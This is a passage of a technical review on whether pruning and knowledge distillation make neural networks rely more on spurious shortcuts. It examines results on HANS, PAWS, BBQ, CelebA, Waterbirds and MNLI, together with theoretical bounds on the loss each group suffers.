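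Accuracy on the PAWS question pairs fell at every step, on both sets. Sampling error is much smaller on the Wikipedia set because it is large. At 40% sparsity, the model lost 2.3 points on that set and 0.4 on QQP. The larger drop on the Wikipedia set is consistent with greater use of word overlap, although it is smaller than the drop on HANS.

Removing whole attention heads had a similar effect. Du and colleagues made three versions of BERT-base, each without 28 of its 144 heads. These versions scored 84.1%, 84.2% and 84.0% on MNLI, almost the same as the original 84.2%, but 55.5%, 53.7% and 55.3% on HANS. Judging by BERT's dimensions, those 28 heads contain only about 5% of the model's weights, but removing them reduced HANS accuracy about as much as removing 20% to 60% of the weights by magnitude. The number of weights removed is therefore a poor guide to how much HANS accuracy falls.

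To see where the pruned models failed within MNLI, Du and colleagues used an existing split of its validation set into easy and hard examples. Gururangan and colleagues made this split in 2018 with a classifier that was given the hypothesis but not the premise. Easy examples are those it classified correctly, so a shortcut in the hypothesis is often enough to answer them.

At 40% sparsity, the pruned model got 91.0% of the easy examples and 74.9% of the hard ones right, a gap of 16.1 points. At 85% sparsity, the gap was 22.7 points. The paper concludes that compressed models overfit the easy examples. But it doesn't report the gap for the unpruned model, so the 16.1-point gap isn't evidence that moderate pruning made it wider. Average accuracy collapses well before 85% sparsity, where the larger gap was measured. The hard set also includes examples that are mislabeled or require difficult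 reasoning, and a generally weaker model would do worse on those too. Results on HANS are better evidence for the claim, because HANS tests a specific shortcut and scores on it fall while average accuracy still holds.

### Large language models

Researchers usually prune large language models after training and often skip the retraining, which would be expensive. A common method is Wanda, which scores each weight by its own size and by the size of the inputs it receives:

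importance = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

Here Wᵢⱼ is the weight and ‖Xⱼ‖ is the overall size of the values at input j when the model processes a sample of ordinary text. Wanda removes the weights with the lowest scores.

In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) applied this method to three instruction-tuned models, using 128 text samples to compute the scores. They measured ordinary performance by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. To measure bias, they used 12,148 ambiguous items from BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social groups. For example, the question might be whether a grandfather or his grandson struggled with a phone, when the text doesn't give enough information to tell. The correct answer is always "unknown", and the other two options each name a person. The stereotype measure is the share of valid answers that name the person the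 stereotype suggests, so a perfect model scores 0 and random guessing scores about 0.33.

| Model | Perplexity at 0 / 50 / 70% sparsity | Stereotype measure at 0 / 50 / 70% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.37 / 4.52 / 7.12 | 0.282 / 0.519 / 0.405 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8.94 / 13.10 / 67.71 | 0.065 / 0.065 / 0.332 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.44 / 5.66 / 19.40 | 0.149 / 0.144 / 0.381 |

At 50% sparsity, Mistral's perplexity rose by 3.5% and its stereotype measure by 83.7%. The score of 0.519 is far above chance, so guessing can't explain it. But the stereotype measure didn't increase in the other two models at that sparsity, even though their perplexity rose much more.

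At 70% sparsity, all three models scored higher than before pruning, mostly because they answered "unknown" less often. Gemma's share of "unknown" answers fell from 92.9% to 33.7%, so it chose each of the three options about equally often, as a model that guesses would. Random pruning, which wrecked the models' ability to predict text, also produced scores of about 0.33.

The higher scores at 70% sparsity don't reflect a stronger preference for the stereotype. Among answers that named a person, the share naming the stereotyped one fell from about 92% before pruning to 50% at 70% sparsity in Gemma, from 71% to 55% in Mistral, and from 74% to 52% in Phi.

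Mistral at 50% sparsity, by contrast, named a person more often than before pruning and still usually named the stereotyped one. Rath and Maliakkal report that "unknown" answers decline steadily as sparsity rises, so their share at 50% must have been at least the 26.5% seen at 70%. Therefore, at least 71% of the answers naming a person were stereotyped, which is about the same share as before pruning or higher.

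This resembles reliance on a shortcut, since the model uses a person's social group to answer a question that the text leaves open. But the ambiguous items contain no core feature that would settle the answer. A model may have become less likely to answer "unknown" and still follow the text whenever it contains the answer. Items in which the text contradicts the stereotype would test this, but the study didn't include any. It also didn't measure average accuracy, and perplexity is a poor substitute.

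How much a pruned network appears to lose also depends on which ordinary test is used. In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed eight attention layers from Mistral-7B-Instruct. The model's average score on five multiple-choice tests went from 69.3% to 69.8%, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 48.4% to 36.2%. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that heavily pruned models often fail to generate answers that they can still pick from a list.

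However, a pruned model can answer a problem wrongly and still be able to solve it. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, removed half of the experts (interchangeable sub-networks, only a few of which process each word) from the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. With one attempt per problem, the pruned model kept 92.8% of the original's accuracy on mathematics and coding problems. With hundreds or thousands of attempts, it solved about as many problems as the original. The three studies show hidden losses of general ability, but none tests whether a pruned model follows a misleading cue more often.

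Most research connecting pruning with bias or shortcuts in large language models addresses a different question. *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026) proposes a pruning method meant to limit bias and tests it on nine models, but its BBQ score is again the share of "unknown" answers. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) uses pruning as a remedy, removing neurons that appear to support shortcuts.

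*Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025) tests pruned models on PAWS, where word overlap is a known misleading cue. Accuracy stayed near 44% at most sparsities and was 55.75% at 80%, which the paper interprets as robustness to pruning. But the task has two possible answers, and the two scores add up to almost exactly 100%, as they would if the models gave one answer to every pair at most sparsities and the other answer at 80%. If so, the models ignored the sentences, and their scores can't show whether pruning changed their use of word overlap.

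A short search in October 2026 found no test showing that a pruned large language model kept its ordinary accuracy but became less accurate on examples where a known cue misleads, though such a test may exist.

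## Why pruning can raise or lower reliance on a shortcut

Pruning can change a network's loss much more on some groups of examples than on others. In *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022) derived a limit on how much loss pruning can add to any one group. Their argument applies to any kind of group, including bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples.

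### How much loss pruning can add to a group

Let θ* be the trained weights and θ̄ the pruned ones, with zeros in place of the weights removed. The step from one to the other is d = θ̄ − θ*. For a group a with average loss J(θ; a), the loss that pruning adds is

R(a) = J(θ̄; a) − J(θ*; a)

If the step is small, a Taylor expansion around the trained weights gives

R(a) ≈ d·gₐ + ½ dᵀHₐd

Here gₐ is the gradient of the group's loss, which gives the direction in which that loss rises fastest and how steeply it rises. The Hessian Hₐ describes the curvature, or how the slope changes along the way. The first term can't exceed the length of d times the length of gₐ. The second can't exceed half the squared length of d times λₐ, the largest curvature in any direction. Together they give the bound:

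R(a) ≤ ‖gₐ‖·‖d‖ + ½ λₐ·‖d‖² + terms of order ‖d‖³

The step d is the same for every group, because all groups share one network. Only the gradient and the curvature differ between groups.

A fully trained network can still have a gradient for each group. At a minimum of the average loss, the overall gradient is zero, but the groups' gradients may only cancel each other out. For two groups with nₐ and n_b examples,

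nₐgₐ + n_b g_b = 0, so ‖g_b‖ = (nₐ/n_b)·‖gₐ‖

The smaller group therefore has the longer gradient. In Waterbirds, 4,555 training images are bias-aligned and 240 are bias-conflicting, so the bias-conflicting gradient would be 19 times as long. But if the network fits every training image almost perfectly, both gradients are close to zero and only the curvature matters. Tran and colleagues state the rule for any number of groups but prove it only for two. With three groups, the gradients of the two largest could cancel, leaving the smallest group with a gradient of zero.

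An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose 90% of the training examples are bias-aligned, with a gradient of length 0.1 and a maximum curvature of 2. The other 10% are bias-conflicting, with a gradient of length 0.9 and a maximum curvature of 10. Pruning moves the weights by a distance of 0.2. The bounds are then:

bias-aligned: 0.1 × 0.2 + ½ × 2 × 0.2² = 0.06

bias-conflicting: 0.9 × 0.2 + ½ × 10 × 0.2² = 0.38

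The actual change also depends on the direction of the step. The table compares two choices of weights to remove, assuming for simplicity that the curvature is at its maximum along both steps.

| Direction of the step | Loss added, bias-aligned | Loss added, bias-conflicting | Loss added on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the bias-conflicting gradient | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.056 |
| Against the bias-conflicting gradient | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.056 |

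Both choices of weights to remove add the same average loss, but one adds 19 times as much loss to the bias-conflicting group as the other does. The gradients of the two groups' losses point in opposite directions, so the gradient terms move loss from one group to the other without changing the average. Pruning can therefore raise or lower the loss on bias-conflicting examples at the same average loss, depending on which weights the engineer removes.

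The bound describes the network immediately after pruning, before retraining changes the weights again. At high sparsity, pruning may change the weights too much for the expansion to be accurate.

### From curvature to the decision boundary

For a classifier with two classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, Tran and colleagues also bound the curvature:

λₐ ≤ group average of [ p(1 − p)·‖∇z‖² + |p − y|·λ(∇²z) ]

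Here y is the correct label (0 or 1), p is the probability that the network assigns to class 1, and z is the logit of p. The derivatives are of z with respect to the weights. The paper uses one symbol for both p and z, but the formula requires derivatives of z. The factor p(1 − p) is larger for examples closer to the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. It is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. The factor |p − y| is the size of the error.

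Examples near the decision boundary can therefore make a group's curvature large, and a small change in the weights can change their predicted class. Tran and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks to classify ethnicity in UTKFace, a set of more than 20,000 photographs of faces, and averaged the results of ten runs. Groups with lower accuracy had larger gradients and greater curvature, and their images were closer to the boundary on average. As sparsity increased, accuracy held steady or rose for the label "White" (42% of the images) but dropped sharply for "Others" (7%).

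A network that relies on a shortcut may be confidently wrong about a bias-conflicting example, placing it far on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Pruning can raise the loss on that example but can't cause a new error. By this argument, accuracy should fall mainly in groups with many examples that the network gets right by a narrow margin. The few bias-conflicting HANS pairs that BERT gets right before pruning could be such examples, but testing this would require measuring their margins.

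### Harm to rare groups is not yet a shortcut

The derivation applies equally to blurred photographs, rare kinds of crab and waterbirds on land, because it doesn't depend on why a group is difficult. It explains greater reliance on a shortcut only with the further assumption that pruning weakens the core feature more than the spurious attribute.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the bird in a picture adds 2 to the waterbird score, a water background adds 1.5, and a land background subtracts 1.5. On land, the total is 0.5, so the network correctly answers "waterbird". If pruning halves the contributions of both bird and background, the total is 0.25 and the answer is still right. If it halves only the bird's contribution, the total is −0.5 on land, which gives the wrong answer, and 2.5 on water, which gives the right one. More answers now depend on the background, although its contribution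 hasn't changed.

The UTKFace experiments can't test that premise because ethnicity was both the label and the group. The exception is an experiment in which Tran and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to classify ethnicity and compared its accuracy across age groups. As sparsity rose from 30% to 90%, average accuracy went from 54.6% to 55.9%, and the gap between the best and worst age groups narrowed from 17.9 to 13.4 points.

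### Choosing weights on biased data

Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning*, ask which weights a pruning method will keep if it evaluates them on data that contain the spurious correlation. They analyse a linear classifier with one core feature, which always equals the label, and D spurious features. In training, each spurious feature equals the label with probability p, independently of the others. In testing, this probability is one half.

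Each weight has a probability of surviving the pruning, written π_core for the core feature and πᵢ for spurious feature i. The ratio αᵢ is the weight on spurious feature i divided by the weight on the core feature. Park and colleagues derive two bounds:

training error ≤ 2 exp( −2[π_core + (2p − 1) Σ αᵢπᵢ]² / (1 + 4Σαᵢ²) )

test error ≤ 2 exp( −2π_core² / (1 + 4Σαᵢ²) )

Keeping a spurious weight lowers the bound on training error but not the bound on test error. A pruning method that keeps whatever reduces training error may therefore keep spurious weights.

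The bounds are very loose. With no spurious weights, the classifier is perfect, yet the bound on its test error is 27%. With 15 spurious weights as large as the core weight, the bound is above 100%. A gap between two bounds this loose doesn't prove that the errors differ.

Suppose a network has three spurious features of equal weight, each matching 95% of the training labels independently of the others. If pruning keeps only those three, the network gets 99.3% of the training examples right by majority vote but only half of the test examples, while a network that keeps only the core feature gets all of both right. The two differ by 0.7 points on training data and by 50 points on test data, so training accuracy is a poor guide to which weights to keep. The training gap would be larger if the spurious features were not independent. Three patches of the same lake, for example, would be wrong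 on the same examples, and training accuracy would be only 95%.

The theory also assumes limited training time. With unlimited training, the core weight keeps growing while the spurious weights level off, so αᵢ shrinks to zero, but this takes extremely long when p is close to 1. In a simulation with 15 spurious features and 500 epochs of training, the average αᵢ rose towards 1 as p went from 0.6 to 0.99. When αᵢ is near 1, the size of a weight hardly indicates whether its feature is core or spurious.

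However, the paper's equations also imply that spurious weights grow more slowly than the core weight. If all weights start equal, the spurious ones stay smaller, so magnitude pruning would remove them first. The theory can therefore explain why pruning on biased data fails to remove a shortcut, but not why pruning would strengthen one. In a deep network, the core feature might depend on many small weights and the background on a few large ones, so pruning would remove the core feature's weights first, but the linear model doesn't cover that case.

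The experiments are consistent with this reading. Park and colleagues tested an earlier pruning method, which learns from the biased data which weights to keep, on Colored MNIST. This dataset consists of handwritten digits, most of which appear in a color tied to the digit. They measured accuracy on test images in which digit and color are unrelated. When 0.5% of the training images lacked their digit's usual color, ordinary training reached 62.4% and the pruned network 61.0%. When the share was 5%, both reached 95.2%. Pruning made almost no difference to how much the networks relied on color.

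### Choosing weights against the shortcut

Park and colleagues' own method changes the data used to choose which weights to keep. They first train a deliberately biased network and treat the training examples it gets wrong as bias-conflicting. They freeze the main network's weights and learn which ones to keep, giving the bias-conflicting examples up to 80 times the usual emphasis. A second loss term pulls together the network's internal representations of bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples of the same class. Finally, they retrain the remaining weights with the same emphasis. When 0.5% of the images were bias-conflicting, accuracy on Colored MNIST rose to 93.4%.

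Retraining accounts for much of the improvement. In a separate comparison with 1% bias-conflicting images and a weaker optimizer, the unpruned network reached 43.1% accuracy. Emphasizing bias-conflicting examples when choosing which weights to keep, but retraining in the ordinary way, raised this to 50.3%. Emphasizing them in both steps gave 84.8%. The same emphasis without pruning gave 73.2%, so pruning helped, but choosing the weights well achieved little when the retraining data reintroduced the correlation.

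Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, prune weights to reduce reliance on the shortcut, without using labels for the spurious attribute. Their method, PRUSC, starts from a network trained by ERM and clusters the training examples by their representations in the last hidden layer. On CelebA, these clusters separate men from women about as cleanly as they separate hair colors, even though the network never received gender labels.

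The researchers then assemble a small training set with equal numbers from each class. They first take examples that lie in a cluster dominated by the other class, such as blond men among men with dark hair. They use this set to learn which weights to keep. One part of the loss preserves classification, and another removes weights. A third, contrastive term breaks up the clusters by pulling together examples of one class from different clusters and pushing apart examples within a cluster. Finally, they fine-tune the network on the same set for a few epochs.

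On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was highest when PRUSC removed about 40% to 50% of the weights. Average accuracy changed little until PRUSC removed about 70% of them, and beyond that both accuracies fell. The table shows, in percent, what each step contributed in a ResNet-18.

| Treatment | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, no pruning | 50.2 | 89.4 |
| Fine-tuning without pruning | 78.9 | 87.9 |
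| Pruning without the contrastive term, then fine-tuning | 41.8 | 91.5 |
| PRUSC pruning, no fine-tuning | 43.7 | 89.6 |
| PRUSC pruning, then fine-tuning | 89.6 | 90.1 |

Fine-tuning the unpruned network on the small set gave most of the improvement. But when Le and colleagues first pruned without the contrastive term, the same fine-tuning left worst-group accuracy 37 points lower. One possible reason is that this pruning removed weights that fine-tuning needed to make more use of hair color. After such pruning, worst-group accuracy was about eight points lower than with ERM and average accuracy was two points higher, although the paper describes worst-group accuracy as unchanged. This drop in worst-group accuracy fits the claim that pruning can increase reliance on a shortcut, but the comparison covers one dataset and includes no measure of variation between runs.

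PRUSC greatly reduced reliance on gender, but it lost about seven points of average accuracy on data like the training data. The averages in the table also don't show this loss, because they come from a nonstandard version of CelebA in which women who aren't blond make up 2% of the training images but 44% of the test images. If the four groups are weighted by their training proportions instead, the published group accuracies imply an average of 97.8% for the ERM network and 90.5% for PRUSC.

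The results on two other datasets were more modest. PRUSC raised a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 82.5% but lowered its average accuracy from 91.5% to 89.4%. On ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion photographs in which colored patches appear only beside benign lesions in training, PRUSC raised worst-group accuracy from 34.4% to 75.1% and lowered the average by 0.8 points.

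### How the network trains before and after pruning

In *A Winning Hand*, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) varied the pruning method while keeping the training data, CIFAR-10, the same. They applied six methods to five networks at sparsities from 50% to 95%, running each combination five times. They tested robustness on CIFAR-10-C, which contains the CIFAR-10 test photographs altered by 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortion.

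Two conventional methods, pruning once before fine-tuning and pruning gradually during training, made the networks less robust, especially at high sparsity. Two rewinding methods moderately improved both accuracy and robustness. They train the network fully, prune it, return either the weights or only the learning-rate schedule to an early point, and train fully again, repeating until the network is sparse enough. Robustness improved most with two methods that never train the weights. They search a network with random weights for a subnetwork that classifies well, though its accuracy is sometimes slightly lower than the original network's.

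The rewinding and conventional methods all remove the smallest weights, so the difference between them probably comes from the retraining. Rewinding also involves much more training in total, which could itself improve robustness. Either way, the results show that removing weights doesn't always make a network less robust.

Tests on distorted images don't show what happens to shortcuts if the distortions have no connection with the labels. Park and colleagues used a different dataset, Corrupted CIFAR-10, in which each class mostly appears with its own kind of distortion during training. When 5% of the training images had a distortion other than the usual one for their class, accuracy on balanced test data was 45.7% for the full network and 44.2% after a standard method removed 90% of the weights. The same method lowered accuracy by 1.1 points on ordinary CIFAR-10, close to the 1.5-point drop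 here, so there was little sign that pruning made the network rely more on the distortions.

How the original network was trained also matters. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, report that larger learning rates, meaning larger steps at each weight update, make networks both less reliant on spurious attributes and easier to prune. They report this across several architectures and datasets, including Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds. In investigating the cause, they emphasize that networks with large learning rates make confident mistakes on bias-conflicting examples during training. These mistakes produce a high loss, which strongly pushes training to correct them.

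They measure how well a network withstands pruning by the share of its accuracy that remains:

prunability = accuracy after pruning / accuracy before pruning

Barsbey and colleagues remove whole neurons or filters, then divide the network's accuracy after pruning by its accuracy before, measuring both on test data without the spurious correlation. They add up these ratios for pruning levels from 10% to 90%. A high ratio isn't enough to show that a network performs well, since one that falls from 55% to 52% keeps 95% of its accuracy but was poor to begin with. If the ratio is low, the cause is still unclear, because the drop could reflect a general loss of ability. Even so, two networks with the same architecture and sparsity may respond differently to pruning if their learning rates differed, which is relevant to any comparison of pruned networks.

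The learning rate may also explain some of the robustness gained by rewinding. Conventional fine-tuning often continues with the low rate from the end of training, while rewinding the schedule restores a higher one. A direct test would be needed to confirm this.

### Limiting the harm to each group

Another approach, from Tran and colleagues, requires every group to have the same loss as the dataset as a whole, without changing how weights are chosen for pruning. In their experiment with age groups, applying this condition after pruning to 90% sparsity reduced the difference between the best and worst groups from 13.4 to 5.0 points, but average accuracy fell from 55.9% to 47.2%.

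*Balancing Act* limits the harm pruning does to each group without requiring equal performance. Hashemizadeh and colleagues set a maximum for each group's excess accuracy gap, which is how much more accuracy the group loses to pruning than the network loses overall, and enforce it while the pruned network retrains. Accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so they adjust the weights using each group's training loss and use the measured accuracies to decide how strongly to enforce each limit. This kept the gaps at or close to the limit on training data, but less reliably on test data. A network can satisfy such a limit by memorizing the few training examples in a small group, which wouldn't help with new ones.

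Limiting reliance on a shortcut in this way requires defining the groups by both label and spurious attribute, which requires labels for that attribute. The limit is also relative to the unpruned network. If an ERM network classifies 41% of blond men correctly, a pruned network that classifies 40% correctly may stay within the limit while relying on gender as heavily as before.

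## What distilled students lose compared with their teachers

A pruned network keeps some of the original network's weights, while a distilled student is a separate network. In standard distillation, all the student gets from the teacher is its outputs on the transfer set. If the teacher has learned to ignore the background behind a bird, the student has to learn this from those outputs.

If a teacher relies on a shortcut, its student may inherit the shortcut and make about as many bias-conflicting errors as the teacher, or it may rely on the shortcut more and make more errors. Suppose an ERM teacher labels 41% of blond men correctly. A student that also scores 41% has inherited the shortcut, and one that scores 25% relies on it more than the teacher does. If the teacher is debiased, the student may not fully acquire its resistance to the shortcut. For example, the teacher might label 90%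 of blond men correctly and the student only 60%.

Determining whether distillation itself did harm also requires comparing the student with a network of the same size trained without a teacher. If that network labels 45% of blond men correctly and the student of the debiased teacher labels 60% correctly, distillation helped, even though the student is 30 points worse than its teacher.

### Students of debiased teachers

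Lee and Lee made both comparisons. They trained the teachers with group DRO, then distilled them on the same skewed training data without spurious-attribute labels for the training examples. For images, the teacher was a ResNet-50 and the student a ResNet-18. For text, the teacher was BERT and the student DistilBERT. They also trained students without a teacher, some with ERM and others with group DRO. The table shows average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in percent. The student results are means of three runs.

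| Dataset | Teacher, group DRO | Student, ERM | Student, group DRO | Student, distilled, α = 0.5 | Student, distilled, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 91.9 / 90.8 | 75.0 / 33.8 | 87.0 / 81.1 | 87.9 / 67.9 | 88.6 / 84.9 |
| CelebA | 92.9 / 90.7 | 95.9 / 44.1 | 93.0 / 86.4 | 95.6 / 62.0 | 93.7 / 84.4 |
| CivilComments | 85.0 / 78.9 | 91.0 / 57.5 | 82.2 / 77.3 | 87.5 / 69.1 | 85.0 / 74.0 |
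| MultiNLI | 80.3 / 78.8 | 50.7 / 14.1 | 50.7 / 47.5 | 57.5 / 46.2 | 57.3 / 51.0 |

The clearest loss is on CelebA at α = 0.5. The student's average accuracy was 2.7 points higher than the teacher's, but its worst-group accuracy was 28.7 points lower, equivalent to misclassifying about 52 more of the 180 blond men in the test set. A general loss of ability can't explain this drop, because average accuracy rose, and neither can the spread between runs, which was only 4.5 points.

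The two averages aren't equal, however. Group DRO trades some accuracy on the common groups for accuracy on the rare ones. The distilled student partly reversed that trade, so its results lie between the teacher's and the ERM student's.

The CivilComments result at α = 1 comes closest to the claim, because teacher and student both averaged 85.0% while worst-group accuracy fell from 78.9% for the teacher to 74.0% for the student. This 4.9-point drop is much smaller than the one on CelebA, but it is several times the 1.0-point spread between runs.

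The fall on MultiNLI from 78.8% to 46.2% is weaker evidence than the one on CelebA, although it is larger and Lee and Lee cite it in their introduction. Average accuracy also fell, from 80.3% to 57.5%, so the student was much worse at the task as a whole. Even the ERM student averaged only 50.7%, whereas Du and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT to 82.3% on MNLI. The difference in test examples is unlikely to account for that 30-point gap. Lee and Lee's own method, which reuses the teacher's last layer, brought the same student to 74.8%, so the other MultiNLI students were probably poorly trained.

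The Waterbirds averages need a different correction because Lee and Lee average over the balanced test set without weighting the groups back to their training proportions. With that weighting, the ERM student's average rises from 75.0% to 95.1% and the teacher's from 91.9% to 92.9%. The averages for the distilled students in the table can't be corrected this way because Lee and Lee don't give those students' accuracy on each group.

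### What the debiased teacher adds

At α = 0.5, the distilled students' worst-group accuracy was still 11.6 to 34.1 points higher than that of ERM students of the same size. On CelebA, the distilled student closed 38% of the gap between the ERM student and the teacher. At α = 1 it closed 86%, probably because the student no longer trained on the labels, which reward the shortcut.

The size of this benefit depends on how poorly the ERM student performed. Lee and Lee added a few layers to every ResNet-18 student to match the size of the student in their own method. The ERM student's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 33.8% with these layers and 18.6% without them. The student distilled at α = 1 scored about 85% either way.

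Small networks can also learn to resist the shortcut without a teacher. The group DRO students, which had the advantage of labels for the spurious attribute, beat the students distilled at α = 0.5 on the worst group of every dataset, though by only 1.3 points on MultiNLI. At α = 1, the distilled students did better than the group DRO students on Waterbirds and MultiNLI and worse on CelebA and CivilComments. Lee and Lee's warning that a distilled student often does worse than a debiased student without a teacher therefore applies mainly to α = 0.5.

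Lee and Lee reran the image experiments with α = 1 and teachers trained by JTT, the method that repeats examples an earlier network got wrong. On CelebA, the student nearly matched its teacher, with worst-group accuracy of 76.7% against the teacher's 77.2% and average accuracy of 94.5% against 94.7%. On Waterbirds, the student's worst-group accuracy was 73.6%, compared with 86.0% for the teacher and 80.5% for a ResNet-18 trained directly with JTT. Lee and Lee suspect overfitting, because the teacher had reached 100% training accuracy in every group. The CelebA result shows that a student can acquire nearly all of a teacher's resistance to spurious correlations, though this teacher was less resistant than the one trained with group DRO.

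### Students of teachers that use the shortcut

If the teacher relies on the shortcut, it is hard to tell whether the student learned it from the teacher or from the data. *ShiftKD* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested distillation from a ResNet-50 to a ResNet-18 on several kinds of distribution shift. One of its datasets is ColorMNIST, a two-class version of the colored digits. The color agrees with the label for 80% of the images in one training set and 90% in another, but for only 10% of the test images. A network that always follows the color therefore scores 10% on the test.

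The teacher scored 11.9%, the distilled student 12.9%, and a ResNet-18 trained without a teacher 11.0%. All three relied almost entirely on color. The network trained without a teacher learned to do this from the data alone, so the student did not necessarily inherit it from the teacher. Students trained with fifteen other distillation methods, most of them more elaborate, scored between 9.9% and 13.0%.

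In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used teachers that relied on color somewhat less. An ERM teacher scored 23.8%. A teacher trained by invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for features that relate to the label in the same way in every training set, scored 26.6%. Their students scored only 10.3% and 11.4%, respectively. Networks of the students' size trained without a teacher scored about the same, 10.2% with ERM and 10.9% with IRM.

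These students relied on the shortcut slightly more than their teachers did, but no more than they would have without a teacher. However, a score near 10% leaves almost no room for any harm from distillation to appear. Neither teacher was debiased, since both scored far below the 50% that guessing would give. The ERM teacher scored twice as high as in the main comparison, so results on this test seem to depend a good deal on the details of training.

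### DistilBERT, MiniLM and their controls

The word-overlap shortcut in MNLI is a better test because a fine-tuned BERT-base partly resists it. Du and colleagues compared BERT-base with DistilBERT, MiniLM and the two undistilled six-layer models of the same size (the first six layers of BERT, and a model pretrained from scratch). The table shows accuracy in percent, with relative bias averaged over the three tasks.

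| Test | BERT-base | DistilBERT | MiniLM | First six layers | Six layers from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.2 | 82.3 | 83.1 | 80.8 | 81.6 |
| HANS | 59.8 | 51.2 | 51.4 | 51.6 | 52.2 |
| FEVER | 86.2 | 84.5 | 84.2 | 84.4 | 85.8 |
| Symmetric v1 | 58.9 | 51.9 | 53.4 | 52.6 | 54.7 |
| Symmetric v2 | 64.5 | 60.4 | 60.7 | 60.4 | 62.6 |
| QQP | 90.9 | 89.9 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| PAWS (Wikipedia) | 48.9 | 48.1 | 46.8 | 46.0 | 46.4 |
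| PAWS (QQP) | 34.7 | 34.6 | 31.0 | 32.4 | 33.9 |
| Average relative bias | 1 | 1.159 | 1.162 | 1.155 | 1.130 |

DistilBERT and MiniLM did much worse than BERT-base on HANS, scoring little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Their ordinary accuracy on MNLI was also lower, by 1.9 points for DistilBERT and 1.1 for MiniLM, so the models aren't being compared at equal average accuracy. The two small models trained without a teacher did about as badly on HANS, so small size is enough to explain the loss.

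Du and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the compression process itself plays a significant role, because both distilled models had a higher average relative bias than both controls. The evidence for this is thin, since DistilBERT's average is 0.004 above that of BERT's first six layers and the study doesn't report how much results varied between runs. On QQP, both distilled models had a lower relative bias than both controls, at 1.006 for DistilBERT and 1.039 for MiniLM, compared with 1.056 and 1.045 for the controls.

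About half of the difference in relative bias between MiniLM and the six-layer model trained from scratch comes from MiniLM's higher accuracy on MNLI rather than lower accuracy on HANS. The accuracies in the table give a relative bias on MNLI of about 1.32 for MiniLM and 1.24 for the six-layer model. If the six-layer model had matched MiniLM's 83.1% on MNLI while keeping its own 52.2% on HANS, its relative bias would have been about 1.28.

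This comparison also can't show whether a student copies what a fine-tuned teacher has learned, because both students came from task-agnostic distillation and Du and colleagues fine-tuned them on labels alone.

In a later experiment, Du and colleagues tested task-specific distillation by fine-tuning BERT-base on each task and then training MiniLM with a weight of 0.9 on BERT's output probabilities and 0.1 on the labels. Compared with training on labels alone, accuracy on MNLI stayed at 83.1%, while accuracy on HANS rose from 51.4% to 53.7%. Accuracy on the first symmetric set rose from 53.4% to 56.5%, though FEVER accuracy fell by 0.4 points. Average relative bias fell from 1.162 to 1.103.

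This comparison isolates the teacher's effect fairly well, because the student had the same architecture, starting weights and MNLI accuracy with and without the teacher. It is evidence against the idea that distillation makes a student rely more on a shortcut. But distillation closed only 2.3 points of the 8.4-point gap between MiniLM and BERT-base on HANS. That gain is about twice the standard error estimated earlier for a difference between two three-run averages, so it is suggestive but not conclusive.

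### Adding a teacher to debiased training

Lee and Lee's distilled students had no protection against the shortcut except their teacher. In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) asked whether a teacher helps when the student's own training already works against the shortcut. They used five sizes of each of four families of networks: BERT, T5 (another language model), ResNet, and vision transformers, which apply attention layers to images. The BERT models had from 2 to 24 layers.

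Cheng and colleagues tested ERM and eight debiasing methods. One debiasing method trains a weak model on only the hypothesis of each MNLI pair, then uses its predictions to reduce the influence of examples that a shortcut can solve. Another retrains only the last layer of an image classifier on balanced data. For each method, they trained networks of every size without a teacher, then used these to teach networks of the same size or smaller, which also trained with that method. They ran each experiment with three random seeds.

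The image datasets were CelebA and Waterbirds, and the text datasets were MNLI and QQP. The out-of-distribution score was worst-group accuracy for images and performance on HANS or PAWS for text. Each student can be compared with its larger teacher and with a network of the student's size that used the same debiasing method alone.

Averaged over datasets and network families, students' accuracy was 5.1 points lower than their teachers' in distribution and 7.3 points lower out of distribution, so the spurious gap widened by 2.2 points. The paper reports a change of 12.7 in the gap, which can't follow from those two losses. Because most of the out-of-distribution loss was matched by a loss of in-distribution accuracy, this comparison doesn't show that students rely more on shortcuts at the same average accuracy. On the text datasets, the out-of-distribution loss was usually between 0 and 5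 points.

Distilled students were on average 1.4 points more accurate in distribution than undistilled networks of the same size. Out of distribution, the average difference was only 0.7 points, and it favored the undistilled networks if the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy widened by 2.2 points, as reported. About two-thirds of that widening therefore came from the students' higher in-distribution accuracy.

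Cheng and colleagues suggest that distillation may add spurious correlations because the teacher isn't fully unbiased. Evidence of harm would be a drop in out-of-distribution accuracy, and on the text datasets that accuracy differed by at most about one point in either direction. A wider gap between ordinary and out-of-distribution accuracy isn't enough, because better ordinary accuracy alone can widen it.

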